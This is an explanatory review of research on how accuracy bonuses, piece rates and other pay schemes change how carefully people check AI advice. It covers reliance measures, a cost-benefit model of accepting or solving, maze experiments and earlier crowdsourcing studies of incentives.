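# How financial incentives affect the effort people put into checking AI advice

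## Basic ideas and how effort and reliance are measured

Many people now have an AI system's answer available when they make judgements, such as when they label images, check figures that software has extracted from documents, or sort genuine reviews from fake ones. They can check the AI's answer, which takes time and attention, or accept it without checking. Researchers who study financial incentives in this setting vary how much participants earn for being right, then record how much participants check and how often they follow the AI.

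*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. In the standard version of the experiment, an online worker has five minutes to classify 30 photographs that the researchers have distorted with noise, an average of ten seconds each. Each correct answer earns 6 pence, up to a total of £1.80. An AI offers advice on each picture and rates its confidence from very low to very high, and the worker can accept the advice or solve the picture alone. Accepting the advice takes almost no effort, while studying the picture for ten seconds might turn a wrong answer into a right one and earn the worker another 6 pence.

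In this field, AI advice means any suggested answer, label, estimate or rating that a person is free to accept or reject. Reliance is how far the person's final answer follows the advice, and an override is a final answer that differs from it. Checking effort is the time, attention or search the person puts into testing the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available.

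Over-reliance means following wrong advice. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice, or rejecting an adviser that is more accurate than oneself. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how the two definitions of under-reliance can conflict. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, so by the overall result they rely too little. Yet when researchers score each answer separately, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying too much. Both descriptions are accurate, so the conclusion depends on whether a researcher scores single answers or a whole session.

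### Ways of paying

Under flat pay, every participant earns the same amount regardless of their answers. A performance bonus is extra pay that depends on accuracy. A piece rate pays for each correct answer. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents per correct classification on top of a base of €5.83, so a participant who got all 16 right earned an extra €1.92. A threshold bonus pays only if accuracy reaches a set level. A tournament pays by rank. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), a review of 97 papers on human-AI decisions, mentions one scheme that gave large bonuses to the two annotators who had made the most virtual money. A penalty takes money away for wrong answers.

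Suppose a worker gets 20 of the 30 pictures right. A piece rate of 6 pence per correct answer pays £1.20, and adding a 6 pence penalty for each error reduces that to 60 pence. A £1.80 threshold bonus for 24 correct answers pays nothing. In a tournament, the worker's pay depends on the other workers' scores.

The schemes also differ in their stakes, the gap in pay between a right and a wrong answer. The gap is 6 pence under the plain piece rate and 12 pence with the penalty. Under the threshold bonus, it depends on the worker's score so far. On the last picture, a worker with 23 correct answers has the full £1.80 at stake, while a worker with 12 has nothing at stake. Workers seldom know their running score, so they have to guess, and researchers cannot assume that workers know the bonus exists. Mixed schemes are common in practice. Kaur and colleagues found a description of the pay in 88 papers,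 47 of which combined a base payment with a bonus.

Most of the evidence comes from Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two online marketplaces for short paid tasks. A researcher posts a task and a price, and the software can randomly assign each worker who accepts to a pay scheme. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice and found that 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers, with about 309 participants on average. These platforms are convenient for studying pay because the workers are there mainly for money. That also limits how far the results apply to a hospital or a court. A crowd worker who judges a mock medical case has no patient to worry about, so the payment scheme has to stand in for all of the consequences.

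### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It needs no extra questions and works in any design, but answers can match by coincidence even when the advice has no influence. For example, if the AI is right on 70% of yes/no questions, a worker who never looks at its advice is right on 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 54% of the questions (42% where both are right and 12% where both are wrong).

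Researchers usually measure over-reliance by how often people agree with advice that is wrong, and 13 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report this measure. It is closer to what an accuracy bonus should change, since a worker who checks should catch some of the errors. But a worker may agree with wrong advice because he or she would have made the same mistake alone. The measure also improves when a worker becomes more suspicious of all advice, so researchers also need to count how often workers reject correct advice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds of error in *Bias in the Loop*. Their participants reviewed suggested carbon dioxide figures from tables in company reports, and the researchers counted undercorrection (errors participants missed) separately from overcorrection (correct suggestions participants changed).

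To tell whether AI advice influenced an answer or merely matched it, researchers can ask for an answer before and after showing the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses this design to measure switching, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant adopts the AI's answer. The measure excludes questions on which the first answer already matches the advice because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, researchers cannot infer reliance from them. Switching shows that the advice influenced people, but not whether they were right to follow it.

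Schemmer and colleagues add correctness by splitting the disagreements in two:

- Relative AI reliance: among questions where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share on which the person ended up with the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among questions where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share on which the person kept the right answer.

In their own experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, participants who saw plain advice scored about 30% on the first measure and 72% on the second. They mostly stuck with their first answers, which helped them avoid bad advice but also made them miss a lot of good advice. A single switching rate would not have shown these two effects separately.

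The two-step design also has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. In research on incentives, requiring a first answer also makes everyone do some of the thinking that a bonus is supposed to encourage, so an effect of pay on checking may be harder to see.

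For numerical estimates, such as a distance or a price, switching is too coarse, because people can move part of the way. The standard measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a participant who first estimates the flight distance between two cities at 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. The participant moved 50 km of the 100 km towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means full adoption. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covered 129 datasets, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) found that people moved an average of 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and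 48% when it suggested high quality. So people usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the advice.

The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that it is unstable when the two are close. For example, someone who moves from 498 to 510 after advice of 500 gets a weight of 6. Many researchers reset values above 1 to 1. Negative values mean that the person moved away from the advice, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) interprets as a sign of distrust. Some papers, including the source of the flight-distance example, use absolute differences, so moving away from the advice, from 400 to 350 km, scores 0.5, the same as the move to 450.

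Average weight on advice can also hide differences between people, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes. A mean of 0.5 may come from people who all move halfway towards the advice, or from a group in which half ignore it and half copy it. If a bonus led some of the copiers to check the advice, the mean might barely change. Like switching, weight on advice doesn't show whether the advice merited that weight.

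### Measures of effort

All of these measures concern the answer. Effort is harder to get at, and researchers usually infer it from one of three things.

In some studies, participants see the advice only if they ask for it, and researchers count the requests. This count measures demand for advice separately from whether participants follow it. It is an ambiguous measure of effort, because a participant may request advice either to check an answer they have already worked out or to avoid working one out.

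Time on task is easy to record and hard to fake in large amounts. Earlier work by Stone and Ziebart, cited by Holstein and colleagues, gives some reason to expect it to respond to pay. People with performance-based pay took longer, examined more information and chose more accurately than people who were rewarded at random. But a long pause may reflect careful checking, indecision or an interruption, and a skilled worker may check well in three seconds. Time limits make the measure even harder to interpret. Under the five-minute cap on the distorted photographs, a worker who looks harder at one picture has less time for the others, so changes in effort may appear only in how the worker divides the time. Where the task allows, records of search, such as whether the worker opened the source document, are better evidence of checking than time is.

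Self-reported mental load comes from a questionnaire, typically a rating of how demanding the task felt. It covers thinking that doesn't show up in clicks or time spent, but a high rating may reflect careful checking, a confusing interface or nerves about the bonus. Self-reports of reliance give some idea of how much ratings are likely to differ from behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed it, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Ratings of effort may match behaviour more or less closely than that, but it would be rash to use them alone.

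### Less reliance is not the same as better checking

If people follow an AI less often after a researcher introduces a bonus, they are not necessarily checking its advice more, as the invented counts below illustrate. Four workers each answer 100 yes/no questions with an AI that is right on 70 of them. Because there are only two options, overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer.

| Worker | Correct advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | Advice accepted overall | Final score |
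|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 100% | 70 |
| Accepts 70 answers at random | 49 | 21 | 70% | 58 |
| Checks, with some slips | 63 | 7 | 70% | 86 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 30 |

The worker who rejects everything has no over-reliance but the worst score in the table, because they rejected 70 correct answers along with the 30 wrong ones. The random accepter and the checker follow the AI equally often, but the checker scores 28 points higher. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the range of possible scores for a set of ten such questions. If the AI is right on seven and a person accepts seven of its answers, that person can score anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they accept.

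Discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, distinguishes people who check AI advice from those who don't. Guo and colleagues separate it from how often people follow the AI by calculating two scores. The first is the best expected score a rational person could reach with the information available. The second is the best expected score for a rational person who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. The gap between the two is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between the second score and what participants achieved is the loss from poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues suggest that poor discrimination may come from a lack of motivation to process the information, and they list better incentives among the possible remedies. If that is right, a bonus that works should shrink the discrimination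 loss, and a change in how often people follow the AI is weak evidence of whether the bonus worked.

This problem has already appeared in research on explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations increased how often people followed correct and incorrect advice by about the same amount. People overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), so there was no sign that they had become better at judging the advice.

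### Why the AI's accuracy matters

When people cannot tell good advice from bad, the AI's accuracy alone decides whether following it less will help. For yes/no questions, Schoeffer and colleagues give the expected score as

expected score = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a)

where r is the share of advice that the person accepts and a is the AI's accuracy. With a 70% accurate AI, each 10-point drop in acceptance costs 4 points of score. With a 90% accurate AI it costs 8. At 50% it makes no difference, and by the same arithmetic an AI that is right only 30% of the time rewards each 10-point drop with 4 extra points. On tasks with more options, overriding wrong advice does not guarantee a right answer, and the comparison is with the person's own accuracy on the questions concerned.

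People with some sense of their own ability can do better than this straight line. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who defers to the AI first on the questions where the worker's own answers are least reliable. Accuracy then rises with reliance, peaks where the worker's own chance of being right equals the AI's, and falls after that. If a bonus or anything else reduces reliance, accuracy rises for workers who are past the peak and falls for those who have not reached it.

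Experimenters determine where that peak lies by choosing the questions. Holstein and colleagues picked ten pictures on which people and the AI do about equally well, ten on which the AI does better and ten on which people do better. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI with 86% accuracy but selected reviews so that its advice was right exactly half the time, and they told participants nothing specific about its performance. There are good reasons to do this, since an AI that seldom errs gives researchers few errors to study. But on those reviews, participants could reject advice at random without lowering their accuracy on average. If the AI had been right at its usual rate, each 10-point drop in acceptance from random rejection would have lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

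## When checking AI advice is worth the effort

For someone paid for right answers, checking AI advice is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer enough to justify the time and attention it takes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) built a simple model of this choice in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, a paper about the design of AI systems, not pay. They argued that a slightly less accurate AI can be more useful if it is reliable on the questions where people accept its advice, so they needed a rule for when people accept it. Holstein and colleagues later used the same rule to work out how pay affects reliance.

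### The accept-or-solve model

A worker sees the AI's advice and can either accept it or ignore it and solve the question alone. The worker earns a reward g for a right answer and pays a penalty b for a wrong one. Accepting the advice takes no effort, but solving the question alone takes effort c, measured in the same units as the pay, whether or not the answer is right.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
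|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | g | −b |
| Solve alone | g − c | −b − c |

Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the worker's own accuracy when solving alone. The average value of each option is then

value of accepting = a × g − (1 − a) × b

value of solving = h × g − (1 − h) × b − c

A worker who wants the highest average payoff accepts when the first value is at least as large as the second:

a × g − (1 − a) × b ≥ h × g − (1 − h) × b − c

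Multiplying out the brackets leaves −b on both sides. It cancels, which gives

a × (g + b) ≥ h × (g + b) − c

Dividing both sides by g + b gives the rule:

a ≥ h − c / (g + b)

If effort had no cost, the worker would accept advice only from an AI at least as accurate as they are. Because it does, they also accept advice from a less accurate AI, as long as the gap in accuracy is no more than c / (g + b). Bansal and colleagues give the example of a person who never makes mistakes, with a penalty equal to the reward and an effort cost of half the reward. The minimum acceptable AI accuracy is then 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%, so even this person should accept advice that is wrong one time in four.

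The stakes are the sum g + b. Only this sum matters in the model, so a 6 pence reward has the same effect as a 3 pence reward with a 3 pence penalty. Under flat pay the stakes are zero, and the inequality before the division becomes 0 ≥ −c, which is always true. A worker who cares only about money and effort should therefore accept all the advice without checking it. Many people on flat pay do check some of it, presumably because they find the task interesting or want to keep a good rating on the platform. The model leaves out those motives.

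Holstein and colleagues conclude that people can over-rely on AI even when they are rational and know exactly how accurate it is. The worker gains by accepting the AI's advice, but whoever needs the answers may lose far more from an error than the worker, who forgoes only a few pence. Higher stakes bring workers' interests closer to those of the people who need the answers, but the two match fully only when effort is no burden to workers. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for correct answers that workers reach without the AI.

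### A worked example

Suppose a worker is right 80% of the time alone, an AI is right 70% of the time, and each right answer earns 6 pence, with no penalty for a wrong one. Solving alone instead of accepting the AI's advice raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.6 pence on average. If the worker values their time at £9 an hour, or a quarter of a penny per second, 0.6 pence pays for 2.4 seconds of work. Holstein and colleagues assumed that solving one of the distorted photographs in their experiment alone takes about 20 seconds, which would cost this worker 5 pence. The worker should therefore accept the advice, even though the AI makes more mistakes than they do.

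With a reward of 60 pence, the same 10 points are worth 6 pence, or 24 seconds of the worker's time, so solving alone is now just worthwhile. The rule gives the same result, since the AI's accuracy is below the threshold of 80% − 5/60, or about 72%. The worker is indifferent at a reward of 50 pence per picture, which would come to as much as £15 over 30 pictures, compared with the £1.80 that Holstein and colleagues offered.

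The example assumes that the worker can use any time saved to earn £9 an hour elsewhere. Under a time limit, the saved time goes to other questions in the same task, which changes the result. At 20 seconds a picture, a worker can solve 15 pictures in the five minutes allowed, or accept advice on all 30. Holstein and colleagues chose pictures on which people and the AI are each right about half the time. At 6 pence per right answer, solving 15 pictures earns about 45 pence and accepting advice on all 30 earns about 90 pence. Multiplying the reward by ten raises these to £4.50 and £9, so accepting still earns twice as much. A worker who solves pictures gives up the reward on those they don't reach, and this loss rises in step with the reward, so higher pay alone gives no reason to switch to solving.

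Higher pay gives people no reason to solve a problem themselves when the AI is more accurate than they are. Solving it themselves lowers their expected reward, even ignoring the effort involved, and a higher reward makes that loss larger. A bonus can therefore leave reliance on the AI unchanged or increase it, even among people who weigh the options correctly.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the worker knows both accuracies, cares only about the average payoff and is equally accurate however high the reward. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that biases and attitudes to risk may lead people to choose differently. A bonus may also make people try harder once they have decided to solve a question, which would raise h as well as the stakes.

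### Checks that catch only some errors

People often check AI advice without redoing the whole task. They may look at a picture with the AI's label in mind, or look up one figure in a table. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Holstein and colleagues include this option, so the calculation that follows extends their model.

A check can help by catching wrong advice, and it can do harm by leading the worker to reject correct advice. For questions with two options, the result compared with accepting everything is

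accuracy gain = (AI error rate × share of errors caught) − (AI accuracy × share of correct advice wrongly rejected)

Suppose the AI is wrong 25% of the time, and the worker catches 40% of its errors but also rejects 10% of its correct advice. Catching errors adds 0.25 × 0.40, or 10 percentage points, to the worker's accuracy, and rejecting correct advice removes 0.75 × 0.10, or 7.5 points. Accuracy therefore rises by 2.5 points, from 75% to 77.5%. At 6 pence per right answer, that gain is worth 0.15 pence a question, which is 0.6 seconds' pay at £9 an hour. Even at 60 pence per right answer, it is worth only 6 seconds' pay.

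Measures of reliance would change much more than the score. Over-reliance would fall from 100% of wrong advice to 60%, and the worker would override 17.5% of all advice. A bonus that persuaded people to check in this way would therefore greatly reduce over-reliance, but a researcher who measured only accuracy might not detect any effect. With two groups of 60 people answering 30 questions each, a true difference of 2.5 points is about 1.7 times the standard error, even if everyone in a group has the same ability. The usual test for statistical significance requires about 2.

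The same worker's checking would do harm with a better AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the worker gains 4 points by catching errors but loses 9 points by rejecting correct advice. The gain is even smaller on questions with more than two options, because the worker can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports an early direct test of the idea that people weigh effort against reward. Its framework is broader than the accept-or-solve model because it includes checking. A person can rely on the AI or engage with the task, either by solving it alone or by verifying the advice. Making engagement easier or more rewarding should therefore reduce over-reliance.

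Researchers tested this in five studies with 731 workers on Prolific. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Participants practised with feedback on their answers, then worked without it. In the first three studies, they received a flat $4 for 20 minutes.

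The researchers varied the effort involved in two ways. They varied the difficulty of the task by using mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares, and the difficulty of checking by adding explanations, such as a highlighted line along the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so participants could find the error by following the line without solving the maze.

Vasconcelos and colleagues measured over-reliance as a percentage, but their statistical estimates can't be in percentage points, because one interval runs up to 153.8 and two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points. The appendix gives the models' formulas but doesn't name a scale. The most likely one is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and estimates on this scale become very large and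 uncertain when one group never accepts wrong advice, which happened in the comparison that produced the 153.8. The multiples below assume the estimates are in log-odds.

In Study 1, some of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggestion, and others also saw the highlighted route. Those who saw only the suggestion over-relied on the AI much more on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlights made no detectable difference on easy mazes, which were already quick to solve. On hard mazes, they cut the odds of accepting wrong advice to about a sixth. The estimate for medium mazes was too uncertain to confirm the reduction the researchers had also expected there.

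Study 2 tested an explanation that was harder to use. Another 170 people received the AI's route as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. Their odds of accepting wrong advice were about five times those of people with highlights, on both medium and hard mazes. Written directions were no better than no explanation. The people with highlights came from Study 1, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two explanations, and other differences between the groups could account for some of the gap.

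Study 3 instead made errors very easy to see. For 16 new participants, the highlighted line stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15, it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody in the blue-line group accepted wrong advice. The group was small, but the result suggests that people reject wrong advice when spotting the error takes almost no effort.

Study 5 measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation of the AI's suggestion. Each of 76 participants chose five times between working with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and working with the suggestion and an explanation for less. After each choice, the software adjusted the lower payment to find the point at which the participant valued the two options equally. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits more (interval 10 to 28) for highlights, the easier explanation, than for written directions. They also gave up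 about 17 credits more for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones. Since 100 credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes, highlights were worth a little under 2 cents more to participants than written directions, which is about what they earned in six seconds at the basic rate of pay.

Mazes suit this theory unusually well, because a route through a wall proves that the advice is wrong. Many explanations only show which features of a case influenced the AI, and a person may need to know the answer already to judge whether those features support it. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations of this kind reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, the opposite of the pattern in Study 1. The two results are compatible if an explanation's effect depends on how much it reduces the work of checking.

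Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in two studies that used questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both studies early because the effects did not look large, and they did not report the results. They suggest that the hard condition was not hard enough because even the longer passages were easy to skim. That may be right, but their support for the idea came after they had changed both the task and one of their hypotheses.

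### One cent against fifty

In Study 4, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the reward while keeping the mazes hard. Half of the 114 participants saw only the AI's suggestion, and the other half also saw the highlighted route. Everyone earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

Checking is probably worth the time at the higher bonus but not at the lower one. If the AI is wrong on a fifth of the mazes, a check that catches every error and leads to the right exit adds 20 points of accuracy. At 50 cents per maze, this is worth 10 cents, or 30 seconds of work at the basic rate of $12 an hour. At 1 cent per maze, it is worth 0.2 cents, or about 0.6 seconds. If people solving alone matched the pilot accuracy of 83.5%, they would beat the AI by only 3.5 points. That is worth less than 2 cents a maze even at the higher bonus, so solving alone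 would be a poor use of time. Under the model, if people respond to the reward, they would probably do so by checking the AI's suggestion.

Over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice, was lower with the 50-cent bonus than with the 1-cent bonus. The estimated difference was 0.93 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), so the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 2.5 times as high with the 1-cent bonus (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3). A person who accepted half of the wrong advice at 50 cents would accept about 72% of it at 1 cent, and someone who accepted 10% would accept about 22%.

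In the same study, the highlights, which made the advice easier to check, reduced over-reliance more than multiplying the reward by fifty did. The difference between having and not having them was 2.47 in log-odds, or about twelve times the odds. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test whether the bonus worked better with highlights than without them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues showed each person both bonuses because people judge gains against a reference point. This makes an effect easier to detect but harder to interpret. Fifty cents may seem generous after 1 cent, and 1 cent may seem insulting after 50, so some of the difference could come from people giving up in the low-paid half. Researchers have also found that in crowd work without AI, a change in pay matters more than the level of pay. Study 4 had no group on flat pay and no group that saw only one bonus, so it can't show how much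 a 50-cent bonus would help on its own. The plan the researchers preregistered before collecting data also did not specify that the bonuses would come in blocks.

The procedure also implies that each person solved about 16 mazes, only four of them with wrong advice, which left roughly two chances per person to observe over-reliance under each bonus. For the bonus comparison, Vasconcelos and colleagues report neither how long people spent nor how often they rejected correct advice, so it is unclear whether people checked more carefully for 50 cents or became more suspicious of all the advice.

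However, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports no reduction in over-reliance when people rating the accuracy of AI-written sentences could earn a bonus. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos says cash bonuses may not be practical outside experiments. She treats them as a stand-in for other benefits of being right, such as personal satisfaction.

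### Calculation, habit or misplaced trust

Many researchers had explained over-reliance without assuming that people weigh effort against reward. In *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, an earlier paper on the first maze study, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue against the view that over-reliance is an inevitable result of how people think. In that view, an explanation, good or bad, makes people trust the AI more, or people start from the AI's answer and fail to move away from it. Zhang, Tong and colleagues suggest another possibility in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, which is that the long series of similar decisions in most experiments may itself make people complacent.

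These accounts predict different responses to higher pay. If people weigh the effort of checking against the reward on each question, a bonus should increase checking only if it is large enough to justify the effort. Even a large bonus should have little effect on advice that people can already check at a glance. If they accept advice out of habit, higher pay should matter little unless it interrupts the routine, and shorter sessions or forced pauses should work better.

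A bonus can backfire when people overestimate the AI's accuracy. Suppose the worker in the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 90% of the time when its true accuracy is 70%. The worker would then expect solving a question alone to earn 0.6 pence less than following the AI at a 6 pence reward, and 6 pence less at a 60 pence reward, before counting effort. The larger reward therefore gives the worker more reason to follow the AI, even though they would be right more often alone. Because the problem is the worker's wrong belief about the AI, telling them its true accuracy would help more than raising the reward.

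In the maze task, over-reliance fell when errors became easier to see and when the reward rose, which counts against the idea that people accept advice whatever the circumstances. The results are less useful for telling whether people weigh effort against reward or act from habit. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents halfway through a session might have prompted them to weigh the two, or simply made them more alert. Vasconcelos and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that fits both explanations. Measures such as making people wait for the AI's explanation reduced over-reliance, though people also followed correct advice less often. The wait may have broken a habit of quick acceptance, or it may have made relying on the AI less worthwhile because it took longer.

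Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether deference to AI is a shallow default that money can correct. Their participants answered six questions about small visual details in films and could ask for AI advice, which the researchers had made almost always wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. They asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 among participants with nothing at stake. Money therefore reduced the demand for advice, as it should if people weigh what they might gain or lose, but most of the demand remained. Saving effort is a poor explanation for the remaining demand, because participants could answer "I don't know" without penalty and with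 less work than consulting the AI. They probably expected the advice to be much better than it was.

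## What bonuses do in crowdsourced judgement tasks without AI

The accept-or-solve model assumes that people put in more effort when a right answer pays more. For a bonus to improve accuracy, that effort must also produce better answers. Psychologists and economists tested both ideas long before such tasks included AI advice, first in laboratories and then on Mechanical Turk. Researchers who now study AI advice pay participants in much the same ways.

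### Laboratory experiments

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies in which people earned nothing, a little or a lot for good performance. Most often, incentives made no difference to average performance. When they did help, it was typically in judgement tasks where people tried harder for money and the extra effort improved their answers. Money did little when almost everyone already did well, or when the task was too hard for effort to help. Introducing a small incentive changed performance more often than raising a small incentive to a large one.

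An experiment by Libby and Lipe, which Camerer and Hogarth describe, shows that extra effort helps people recall things from memory much more than it helps them recognise things they have already seen. Participants studied 28 controls that accountants might look for when auditing a firm. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each control they remembered, with an extra $5 for the five best performers. Performance pay led people to work about three minutes longer. They recalled 12.0 controls, compared with 9.8 on flat pay, and recognised 16.3 on a list, compared with 15.8.

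In a few studies, money made people less accurate, and one of these involved something close to AI advice. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen showed people the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which had won honours. In one condition, they supplied a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. People without performance pay generally used the formula and got 66% right. People who could earn 10 cents a prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Camerer and Hogarth interpret this as extra effort that did harm, though the experimenters did not measure effort directly. Camerer and Hogarth expect many of the negative results to be controversial and suggest trying to replicate them. They chose their studies partly by what they happened to know and refer readers to more careful surveys, including one by Bonner and colleagues.

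### The size of a bonus and changes in it

In 2009, Mason and Watts published two early experiments on pay and crowd work. In one, people put shuffled traffic-camera photographs back in order. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) reports that Mason and Watts paid a fixed amount per task and let workers do as many tasks as they liked. Higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. Yin and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a worker on fixed pay per task earns most by doing the minimum acceptable work and moving on. The Pennsylvania Gazette, however, reports that the researchers also promised a bonus for accuracy, which would make the result harder to explain.

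Yin and colleagues tested bonuses that clearly depended on performance. Each worker on Mechanical Turk did two tasks of the same kind in a row. In one experiment, workers had three minutes to click a green button that kept switching places with a grey one, and they earned the bonus if they made more than 400 correct clicks. In the other, they earned it by finding all five differences between two pictures. Every task paid 1 cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. The researchers randomly assigned workers to ten pairs of bonuses: four in which the bonus stayed the same, three in which it rose from 4 cents, and three in which it fell to 4 cents. They analysed 100 workers per bonus pair in each experiment.

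When the bonus stayed the same, its size had no detectable effect on clicks, differences found or time spent, but changing it between tasks did have an effect. The table compares workers whose bonus changed with workers who kept their starting bonus. Each figure is the difference between the two groups' changes in performance from the first task to the second.

| Change in bonus | Correct clicks | Picture differences found (of 5) | Time on the pictures |
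|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 32 cents | +49 | +0.30 | +95 seconds |
| 32 to 4 cents | −64 | −0.76 | −59 seconds |

Yin and colleagues' explanation is that workers have no fixed idea of what a small task should pay, so they judge the next bonus against the first. A survey by Mason and Watts supports this. Workers who earned more also named a higher sum as fair pay, and at every pay level the sum they named was more than they had received.

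The evidence that the size of a bonus doesn't matter is weaker than the evidence that changing it does. In a regression for the second picture task, each extra cent of bonus was associated with 0.004 more differences found, with a standard error of 0.004. A bonus 28 cents higher could therefore lead workers to find up to about a third of a difference more, roughly the same effect as raising the bonus between tasks. Yin and colleagues also excluded workers who misreported how the second bonus compared with the first, who made up between a sixth and about a fifth of each sample. The results therefore describe workers who had noticed the bonuses, and the effect of a change on all workers may be smaller.

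### Tasks on which effort helps

Yin and colleagues had no group without a bonus, so they could not tell whether a bonus of any size was better than none. Ho, Suri and colleagues included such a group in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). They paid workers on Mechanical Turk 50 cents to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling errors. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found. Those offered the bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those who were not.

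Ho and colleagues varied the bonus in a follow-up with 451 workers. Five cents made little or no difference, and $1 was only slightly better than 50 cents. They use this pattern to reconcile two earlier results. Shaw, Horton and Chen found little benefit from performance pay in 2011, but their bonus was only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. Yin and colleagues' bonuses were all at least four times the base payment, so even the smallest may have got as much effort as workers were willing to give. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. A large enough bonus improved scores, but a very small one led to lower scores than no bonus.

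This reconciliation works only if workers judge a bonus relative to the base payment. In cash terms, Yin and colleagues' smallest bonus was 4 cents for a task of about three minutes, less than the 5 cents that barely improved proofreading. Ho and colleagues kept the base payment at 50 cents whenever they offered a performance bonus, so they did not test whether workers respond to the ratio rather than the cash amount. Alternatively, a constant bonus may have had no effect at any size in Yin and colleagues' tasks.

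The size of the bonus mattered more than the accuracy needed to earn it. Workers offered $1 for finding 25% of the errors others found caught 1.1 more errors than the control group, though this gain was not statistically significant at the usual level. With a 75% threshold, they caught 1.2 more. At 100% there was no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. Another group had to find five errors, almost the same requirement as 25% of 20, and found 1.9 fewer errors than the 25% group. Workers did not know how many errors the article contained, so those with the percentage target may have aimed higher than they needed to.

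Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks to see where bonuses help. They call a task effort-responsive if trying harder produces better work, and they used time spent as a rough measure of effort. Workers who spent longer proofreading found more errors, at a rate of 0.42 per extra minute. Workers who spent longer judging whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical gave more correct answers, at a rate of 0.17 per extra minute. Bonuses improved performance on both tasks. Workers who took longer to copy out handwriting or transcribe short clips of heavily accented speech were not detectably more accurate, and bonuses produced no clear improvement on those tasks.

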